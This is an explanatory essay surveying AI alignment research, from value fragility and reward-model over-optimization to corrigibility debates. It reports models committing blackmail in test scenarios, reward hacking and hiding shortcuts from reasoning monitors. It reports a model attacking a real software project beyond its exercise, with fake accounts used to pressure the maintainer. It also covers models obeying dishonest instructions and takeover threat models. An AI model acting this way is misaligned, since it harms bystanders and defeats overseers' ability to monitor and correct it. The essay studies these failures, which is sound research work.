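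The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. A large collection of these documents and stories cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described only difficult conversations. The researchers then tested whether such gains would last by putting several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage.

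This is some of the best evidence that humane behaviour can carry over. A model that had learned only to give good advice behaved better when it had to act, which would be surprising if it had merely memorized test answers. But the researchers tested their own company's models on a few invented scenarios, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encouraged it.

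In the less successful experiments, training on imitations of the test lowered the measured misconduct without improving results on the broader audit. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model was much safer than it was.

### How far the lessons carry

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team had spent part of the year investigating real misconduct by Claude, including cyber exploits against real people and systems.

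The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over well but the most obvious one doesn't, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice. Lindsey's gloomier assessment is more useful for predicting what kind of AI companies will build, because they will also use methods that work less well than the best one in a published experiment.

Another hopeful result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods to fix ten known faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced human researchers devised in up to eight hours. However, all ten faults already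 had public tests, and pessimists most fear faults that nobody knows how to test for.

Unwanted traits can carry over as well, even when developers try to keep them out. Developers often have one model, the teacher, write the examples used to train another. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through this kind of training but not reinforcement learning. The model was confused about the date and would commit blackmail in a contrived scenario, and it seemed to have inherited both traits from its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed the traits, but deleting the prompts didn't. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the examples transmit the traits.

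Carlsmith objects to treating every failure of this kind as a step towards disaster. He gives the example of image classifiers, which can mistake a gorilla for a school bus after tampering that wouldn't fool a human. They are clearly alien in some sense, but they work decently on most new pictures. An AI's values could similarly fail in odd cases but not in the ones that matter, or fail without leading it to seize power. He accepts that someone has to show which cases those are, and thinks researchers have only begun to study how AIs generalize. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers one way to study this, by measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

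### A character learned from text

The *persona selection model* proposed by Marks and colleagues would explain many of these results. On this theory, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge number of characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a kind and competent helper, so training on such programs makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in other ways too.

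Studies of the inner workings of models support the theory. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when the model was emergently misaligned. They could increase or reduce the misconduct by strengthening or weakening the pattern. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning apparently drew on villains the model already knew rather than creating a new one.

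The theory also offers an explanation for a strange answer from Claude Opus 4. Researchers wrote the start of a private thought in which the model was hiding its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. But its training data probably included many stories and essays about AI, and the model supplied the secret goal that an AI in one of them would have.

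It is less clear whether the underlying model has goals apart from the Assistant's. Some people picture it as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled alien that wears the Assistant as a mask and has purposes of its own. Others see it as more like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals. Marks and colleagues gave a trained Claude model a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format. The model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a pure predictor might. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, which implies that the model should have the same goals in any format.

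Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between asking for help with an easy dice problem and asking for help poisoning a city's water. They stopped before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Before its assistant training, the same model gave the two results about equal odds across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had somehow influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question.

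If the theory is right, the AI we are likely to get is humanlike, which is part of what Page and Dietrich hoped for. But a character assembled from human writing could be vain, resentful or cruel, and if it had great power, it might behave as powerful people do. Carlsmith adds that an AI's situation would be very strange for a human. We expect an AI to let its makers retrain it or shut it down, and a humanlike character might react to that as a human would.

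### A system that fails at random

An AI that fails may also not be pursuing any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how often this is so by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of error and variance is the random part. Suppose every arrow an archer shoots lands 3 centimetres to the left of the target. The bias is 3 and the variance is 0, so the error, which is bias squared plus variance, is 9. If half of another archer's arrows land 3 centimetres to the left and half land 3 centimetres to the right, they are on target on average, so the bias is 0. The variance is 9, and the error is again 9. The researchers call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first archer and 1 for the second. An AI with a wrong goal should resemble the first archer.

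The researchers gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

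Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In the open Qwen3 family, they became more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less so on the hardest. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

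Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their experiments can't fully support this. All the tasks used to separate bias from variance had a clear right answer, and the researchers believe that the training rewards for such tasks matched what the designers wanted. They acknowledge that if the rewards were badly specified, which is when pessimists expect AIs to learn proxies, the consistent part of the error might come to dominate as models improved.

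Error-incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are random rather than systematic, so it can rise even as the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. Random failures in pursuing a goal also don't show that there is no goal, since a burglar who fails to open half the locks he tries still has a consistent aim.

Incoherence wouldn't set AI apart from people either. The researchers report a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent to the first group generally seemed less coherent to the second.

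### How likely each kind of AI is

If bad behaviour by an AI makes alien motives more likely, good behaviour must make them less likely, but people often count only the bad behaviour. Carlsmith recalls the alarm over Sydney, the erratic early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, which many people took as a sign that AI minds are alien. Few of them changed their minds in the other direction when later assistants turned out to be fairly reasonable.

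Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model has alien motives. You expect a test to reveal misconduct 60% of the time if the model has them and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Your probability of alien motives should then rise to 75% if the test reveals misconduct and fall to 33% if it doesn't.

A pessimist can reply that a clever alien AI would behave well to hide its motives. That might be true, and it would make good behaviour weaker evidence of humane values. But a pessimist who dismisses good results as acting can't then treat every bad result as evidence of alien motives. If an alien AI hid its motives so well that it misbehaved in only 20% of tests, the same rate as a humane one, misconduct wouldn't help us tell the two apart either.

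Carlsmith himself finds alien motives plausible. He cites an OpenAI model that kept repeating "they parted illusions" in its private reasoning while considering whether to cheat. But when he spoke, he had not seen a model reason that it wanted a world humans would find worthless and should therefore take over. Any assessment should also weigh the real misconduct that Lindsey's team has investigated since then. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so reading a model's reasoning may reveal less about its motives.

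Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who knows these failures well, still wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average human would want. He thought the choice would be close but that he would probably pick Claude. He remained very worried about future models.

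These studies don't give probabilities for each kind of AI, but together they suggest a rough ranking by likelihood for systems built like today's. The most likely is a humanlike character of uneven quality, which behaves decently in much of what its training covered but follows proxies where training rewarded them. A reliably wise and benevolent AI is much less likely, since Anthropic's best results took deliberate effort and still left gaps. An AI with one alien goal, like a powerful version of the CoinRun agent, also seems much less likely, because the misaligned language models in these experiments mostly resembled human villains or fictional robots. Any of these systems would probably fail incoherently at times, especially on long tasks.

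More reinforcement learning could change this order. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting values, without human examples, so an AI can pursue goals without a humanlike character. They expect this to become more plausible as the amount of later training grows, although they didn't notice their theory becoming less useful in 2025, when companies substantially expanded that training. Training on tasks can also reinforce reward hacking. The more of an AI's ability comes from this stage, the more likely it is to pursue proxies, but no experiment has yet shown how much more likely that would be for a superintelligence.

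## How much is lost when a proxy is pursued hard

An AI that pursues a proxy may still do a lot of good. A chemistry student who cares only about marks usually learns some chemistry, and a company that cares only about profit usually makes things people want. Pessimists expect much worse results from an AI pursuing a proxy, because a superintelligence would pursue it much harder.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Goodhart's law

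Yudkowsky gave the boldest version of this view in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, where he wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. *Value fragility* is the claim that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values yields a future with almost no value. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% like the person you wanted. One of his examples is an agent that has human values except that it never gets bored.

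The usual explanation for why small errors would matter so much is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a government judges schools by exam results. A school might first teach better, then drill its pupils on past papers, and finally expel the weak ones. All three steps raise the results, but only better teaching improves anyone's education.

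Goodhart's law covers several different effects, and some are much milder than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a mild one, in which the measure equals the true value plus random noise. If both follow a bell curve, then on average

true gain = measured gain × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

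If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 points above average is only about 2 points better. Choosing a higher score still gets you something better on average, so this kind of error can't ruin the future.

Value fragility depends on a harsher effect called *extremal Goodhart*, in which the measure tracks true value among familiar options but not among extreme ones. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. A superintelligence would search a far larger range of possible futures than anyone has considered. The AI's values and ours would no longer be correlated there, so its favourite future would be worth no more to us, on average, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing.

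The claim that the correlation disappears is the weak step in the argument, because the correlation might only weaken. The AI's favourite future could then still be much better than a random one. Carlsmith calls the existing arguments for value fragility fairly underdeveloped, and the same reasoning would apply to differences between humans.

### What a proxy does to the things it omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about a common kind of wrong goal, one that leaves out some of what matters. It opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did too.

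In one model, a human cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a fixed goal that counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one feature means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal, either until the score can go no higher or without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the goal includes. This happens even if the robot has no ill will towards the human.

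A low level of some features might still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Write *U*(*s*) for the human's utility in a state *s* of the world, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the condition that there are enough resources for that state. Suppose that for every utility level *u*, the set of states with

*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact, meaning roughly that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than *u*. Then for any *u*, however terrible, optimizing any incomplete goal eventually brings the human's utility down to *u* or lower, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the compactness condition is necessary for this guarantee. It holds, for example, if each feature adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, as long as utilities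 and costs simply add up across features and costs don't become negligible.

Several of the other assumptions are doubtful. The goal gives the omitted features no weight, whereas an AI trained on human text and ratings probably picks up at least some concern for most of what people talk about. Some features also can't fall very far. The amount of music in someone's life can't drop below zero, for example, although pain can keep getting worse. The model also makes every good compete with every other, although in practice many support each other. For example, a car company can't keep increasing its sales if its workers go unfed.

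The remaining assumptions are that nobody ever changes the goal, that the robot pursues it as far as possible, and that the human can affect the world only through the robot. These are unrealistic for a chatbot, which its developers can retrain, but much more realistic for a superintelligence that has already taken over.

### A budget with four goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a website that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to maximize only the first two. Well-being is extremely hard to measure anyway.

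Suppose a budget of 100 is split among four goods, each worth the square root of what is spent on it. An even split gives each good 25, for a total value of 4 × √25 = 20. The proxy includes only two of the goods, so an AI that maximizes it spends 50 on each of those and nothing on the others. The total value falls to 2 × √50, or about 14.1, a loss of 29%.

Now suppose that true value is the geometric mean of the four amounts, which is the fourth root of their product. The even split scores 25. The proxy's split scores 0, because it includes an amount of zero. The AI has done the same thing as in the previous case, but the loss is now total instead of less than a third.

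| How the goods combine | Even split: 25, 25, 25, 25 | Proxy's split: 50, 50, 0, 0 | Nearly the proxy's split: 49, 49, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 20 | 14.1 | 16 |
| Geometric mean | 25 | 0 | 7 |

The loss depends on how well the goods can replace one another. In a plain sum they replace each other perfectly, so it doesn't matter that the proxy ignores two of them, but in a geometric mean no amount of one good makes up for having none of another.

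Yudkowsky's phone number analogy assumes that total value behaves like the geometric mean of the separate goods. Suppose there are ten goods, the proxy counts nine of them, and 100 units of resources are split equally among the goods being pursued. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, leaving out the tenth good lowers it from 31.6 to 30, a loss of 5%. If total value is the geometric mean, it still falls to zero, because the tenth good gets nothing.

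Human values probably include some things that multiply the value of everything else and some that add to the total. Consciousness seems to multiply, since Soares's puppet shows are worthless with nobody there to enjoy them, however good the scripts are. Music seems to add. A world without it would be sadder, but people could still love their children and enjoy their dinner. So the argument for fragility is strong if an AI might leave out consciousness, and much weaker if it would leave out only some of the things that make conscious lives better.

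The last column of the table shows that if the AI spends just 2% of the budget on the omitted goods, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 7, more than a quarter of its maximum. Christiano thinks an AI might spare humanity if it cared about us even a trillionth as much as about its other goals. But if the AI spent only a trillionth of the budget on each omitted good, the geometric mean would be about 0.00007, so people could survive while almost all of the rest of the universe was wasted.

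*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile mainly while somebody is trying to define them. If an AI's goal included a complete and correct account of what we value, adding an unrelated goal would not necessarily spoil the result. One response adds that a system can produce a lot of something without aiming at it, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide. An AI civilization might likewise produce knowledge or even happiness as a by-product. But carbon dioxide also illustrates the problem, because the economy damages the climate in pursuit of other things. And if a welcome by-product used up resources, an AI that optimized hard enough would find a way to stop producing it.

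### Why early results can mislead

A proxy can work very well at first. Suppose the AI takes over a world that spends 10 on each of the two counted goods and 20 on each of the omitted goods, with 40 left unspent. If each good is worth the square root of the amount spent on it, this world is worth 15.3. If the AI spends the spare 40 on the counted goods, the value rises to 19.9, almost the maximum, and anyone judging the AI at this point would be very pleased with it. After that, it can raise its score only by taking from the omitted goods. Once they receive nothing, the value has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

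Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to require the AI to leave the omitted features unchanged, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. In the example, the AI would stop at 19.9. Unfortunately, this requires it to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

People can also keep revising the goal as the world changes, so that it always includes whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees steady improvement up to a point if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their revisions. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But if a robot could wreck something the goal leaves out for a negligible gain in its score, the safest policy would be to switch it off immediately.

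### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models in 2022. They studied *reward models*, models that developers train to predict which replies people prefer. Researchers had noticed that optimizing an assistant too hard to score well on a reward model made its replies worse, but measuring the effect was expensive because it required many human judgments.

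The researchers therefore replaced the human with a "gold" reward model, whose scores stood in for what people really want. This model had 6 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimized replies to score highly on the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored them.

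They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which a model writes *n* replies and the smaller reward model picks its favourite. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. The curves fitted these formulas:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* measures how far the optimized replies have moved from the model's original ones. *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant *α* sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the gains shrink as *d* grows. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). If the formula still holds at twice that distance, the gold score is back at its original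 level.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using *n* up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Simple bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, because it would only have made the improvement smaller than the proxy indicated.

Some results are encouraging. Reward models that were larger or trained on more data led to better replies and less over-optimization. A larger assistant also didn't exploit the reward model's mistakes more than a smaller one did, although it gained less from the training. If that held for much more capable systems, greater ability wouldn't by itself make the problem worse. But the researchers mainly compared assistants with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both small by today's standards.

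Some newer methods train the assistant directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimize too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for the length of the replies didn't help and may have made things worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement was roughly proportional to

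√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far developers let the model move from its starting point, which is *d*² in the earlier notation. Whichever of log *M* and *K* is smaller sets the limit. If developers optimize beyond what their data can support, they gain nothing more and risk making the model worse.

Because of the logarithm, adding data helps very slowly. To double the improvement, log *M* has to quadruple, so a developer who had reached the limit of what 1,000 comparisons allow would need roughly a trillion. Aouad and colleagues review earlier studies in which combining several reward models, or deliberately assuming the worst about uncertain scores, also reduces over-optimization. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent that optimizes outcomes over a large enough range of possibilities ends in catastrophe with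 high probability.

The experiments support Goodhart's law much better than they support value fragility. They show that a learned proxy can go from helpful to harmful as optimization increases, but the harm was worse replies, which is far less severe than a worthless future. The researchers could also see the point where more optimization started to make replies worse, because they could check the gold model at any time, whereas nobody has a gold model of human values that would show when to stop.

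### A penalty on what the model writes

In October 2026, Google reported an accidental example of Goodhart's law. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

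Gemini 4 Argon seems to have taken more shortcuts and mentioned a smaller share of them, judging by figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Open talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

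This was a small run that wasn't part of training any model Google released, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Here, unlike in Gao's experiment, optimization spoiled the evidence people rely on. A developer who saw only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less, when it was apparently cheating more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy requires people to notice what is going wrong and revise the goal, which they can't do if that evidence is misleading.

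### Carlsmith's reply: an AI that follows instructions

In a 2025 essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, meaning that if an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard for values that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to us. He also grants that current methods probably wouldn't get the values exactly right. But he denies that developers have to build that kind of AI.

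Carlsmith borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between *sovereign* and *corrigible* AIs. A sovereign AI wants exactly what humanity would want after reflection, so people could safely let it run the galaxies with no way to stop it. A corrigible AI doesn't share our values exactly, but it lets people correct it and doesn't seize power. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for AIs that safely follow instructions, which is close to corrigibility.

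Such an AI would rely mainly on rules about its own actions. A person who follows a rule of this kind against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later, because the rule applies to the present act and not the total number of lies. An instruction-following AI would likewise check whether an action follows its instructions. If it instead tried to maximize instruction-following over time, it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

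Carlsmith thinks rules like these can tolerate more error than goals can. He compares recognizing a cat in a photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. A program with a slightly wrong standard for what counts as a cat can still sort most new photographs correctly. But the image that scores highest by that standard might not look like a cat to us at all, because maximizing the score leads to images where the program's standard differs most from ours. He thinks refusing to seize power is more like sorting photographs.

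Carlsmith also imagines two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", an alien concept that agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some cases. If honesty is enough to stop the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may well stop the second, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations that come up. People also disagree about what counts as honest in odd cases, and they still trust each other. He complains that pessimists have argued that values are fragile but haven't made a similar argument about corrigibility.

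Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that one such preference doesn't have to determine what the AI does. The AI might also dislike breaking rules, or fear what would happen if it tried to take over and failed. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI.

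The reply does little to support replacing humans with AI. Carlsmith's AI is tolerable because people still decide what to do with the future, and he explicitly says developers don't need to build an AI fit to be dictator of the universe. If people gave his instruction-following AI lasting authority and stopped correcting it, they would lose the protection that made its strange motives acceptable.

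### What Carlsmith concedes, and the pessimists' answer

Carlsmith admits that companies will want at least some AIs to pursue results over several years, and that this conflicts with the rules. An AI told to make as much money as possible without lying has a reason to look for a profitable deception that doesn't quite count as a lie. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. Giving the rule absolute priority might make the AI too cautious to be useful, but if the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when the stakes are high enough.

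He also worries that an AI might come to understand the world in new terms and find that its old concept of lying no longer applied. Alien motives would make its behaviour harder to predict, and it might behave well during testing in order to get power later. Corrigibility may also be unnatural for a highly intelligent mind, which might want to do things its own way.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better goal for now than a sovereign one, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too. Yudkowsky describes such an AI as one that somehow doesn't kill us and take the galaxies, even though almost any goal would give it a reason to. He has argued that powerful AIs will tend to act as if they were maximizing a single consistent goal, because an agent that doesn't can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so an AI that followed rules about actions might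 not keep following them. Carlsmith answers that an agent can have consistent preferences at any moment and still follow rules, and that any disadvantage from following them may be small.

They also answer that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike any in its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options than today's AIs, which face such situations only occasionally. Honesty and schmonesty might often differ in those situations. Carlsmith finds this plausible but not inevitable. He suggests that developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it such an opportunity.

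Yudkowsky has also moved away from his 2009 examples. He explained that the book says little about value fragility because he no longer expects a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not music. He thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. Instead, an AI might get some values roughly right in training, but maximize them outside training in ways very different from what its makers hoped. If so, the example of a proxy that counts two goods out of four is too optimistic, because that proxy gets those two right.

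His case therefore depends less on value fragility and more on how training generalizes, where the evidence is mixed. Carlsmith's optimism depends on the same evidence. He hopes AIs of intermediate ability will follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025 did, and that people can use them to find safer ways of building more powerful systems. He is much closer to the pessimists about full superintelligence. He thinks relying on strange, poorly understood motives to keep a superintelligence from seizing power would be extremely dangerous, and that people should try very hard to avoid it.

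## How models and people behave on comparable tests

Many people who talk to chatbots every day conclude that chatbots already behave better than people do. A chatbot doesn't lose its temper, and it will explain the same tax form five times without complaint. If this good behaviour extended beyond conversation, it would be better evidence for AI than any theory of training, because it would come from systems that exist. Checking whether it does requires comparing actual models with actual people, which is the kind of comparison Demsetz asked for.

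### Moral advice

People seem to prefer a model's moral reasoning to a human's when they don't know which is which. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults short written judgments about whether various acts were wrong, some by undergraduates and others by OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. When they were told afterwards that a computer had written some of the answers, they identified those more often than chance, perhaps because the answers seemed too good to be a person's.

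In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much stronger opponent than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They had 900 Americans rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 of those dilemmas. Raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Even a slight win over a leading moral philosopher is impressive, and GPT-4o is far behind today's models.

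These ratings are good evidence that models have detailed information about what people value, but weak evidence of what a model would do, because giving advice requires no sacrifice from the adviser. Readers may also respond to how the advice is expressed as much as to its content. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes how emotional expressions, personal views and displays of confidence lead people to see a chatbot as more humanlike, particularly when it gives moral advice.

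Human experts can endorse much stricter moral standards than they follow. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). Of the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their previous evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. Anyone who chose a ruler by comparing essays on animal welfare would pick an ethicist, but animals might be treated little better as a result.

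### How honest people are

Psychologists and economists have measured ordinary dishonesty many times, often with dice. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but an honest group would report 3.5 on average, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig combined 565 experiments of this and similar kinds, covering 44,050 choices. How much people lied depended on the size of the reward, who would bear the cost, and their age and gender. They lied more in laboratories than in the field. The researchers found substantial signs of publication bias, so the published experiments may not be typical of all the ones psychologists ran.

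In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled data from 90 studies and found that people gave up, on average, about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Suppose people roll a die in private and receive one dollar for each spot they report. Honest people would earn $3.50 on average, and people who always reported a six would earn $6. People who kept a quarter of the possible gain would earn about $4.10. The participants were fairly honest given that they couldn't be caught, though they stood to gain only a few dollars by lying.

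### The same dishonest instructions

Few experiments give people and models the same moral test, but *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes close. The study included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole*. Some participants acted as bosses, who profited if an agent, either another person or a machine, misreported results for them.

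People cheated more when they could profit from a machine's lie without explicitly ordering it. According to *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with members of the research team, 95% of people stayed honest when they did the task themselves. Only 12% to 16% did when they could give a machine a broad goal, such as earning more money.

Köbis and colleagues found that human agents who received a blatantly dishonest instruction carried it out in full only about 25% to 40% of the time, while the language models usually complied. Forbidding the specific kind of cheating made the models comply less often but usually didn't stop the cheating altogether.

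The human agents clearly behaved better, but the test measured willingness to obey a dishonest person, which is a different fault from having dishonest aims. In the terms used earlier, a model that cheats on request is aligned with its user and does something bad anyway. The result is therefore more worrying for people who fear human misuse of AI than for those who fear what AI will do by itself. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced them several times since.

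### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The worst behaviour they saw, in July 2026, was behaviour nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

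In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It also created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Honestly mistaking a stranger for a simulation would be a factual error, and much less alarming than not caring. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the model had made this mistake or did not care.

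On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model resume its task, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

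After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Since the model usually obeyed an explicit prohibition but attacked despite information about the victim, its restraint looks more like imperfect obedience than concern for strangers.

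Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, asked separately, they said attacking would harm real people. They were Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

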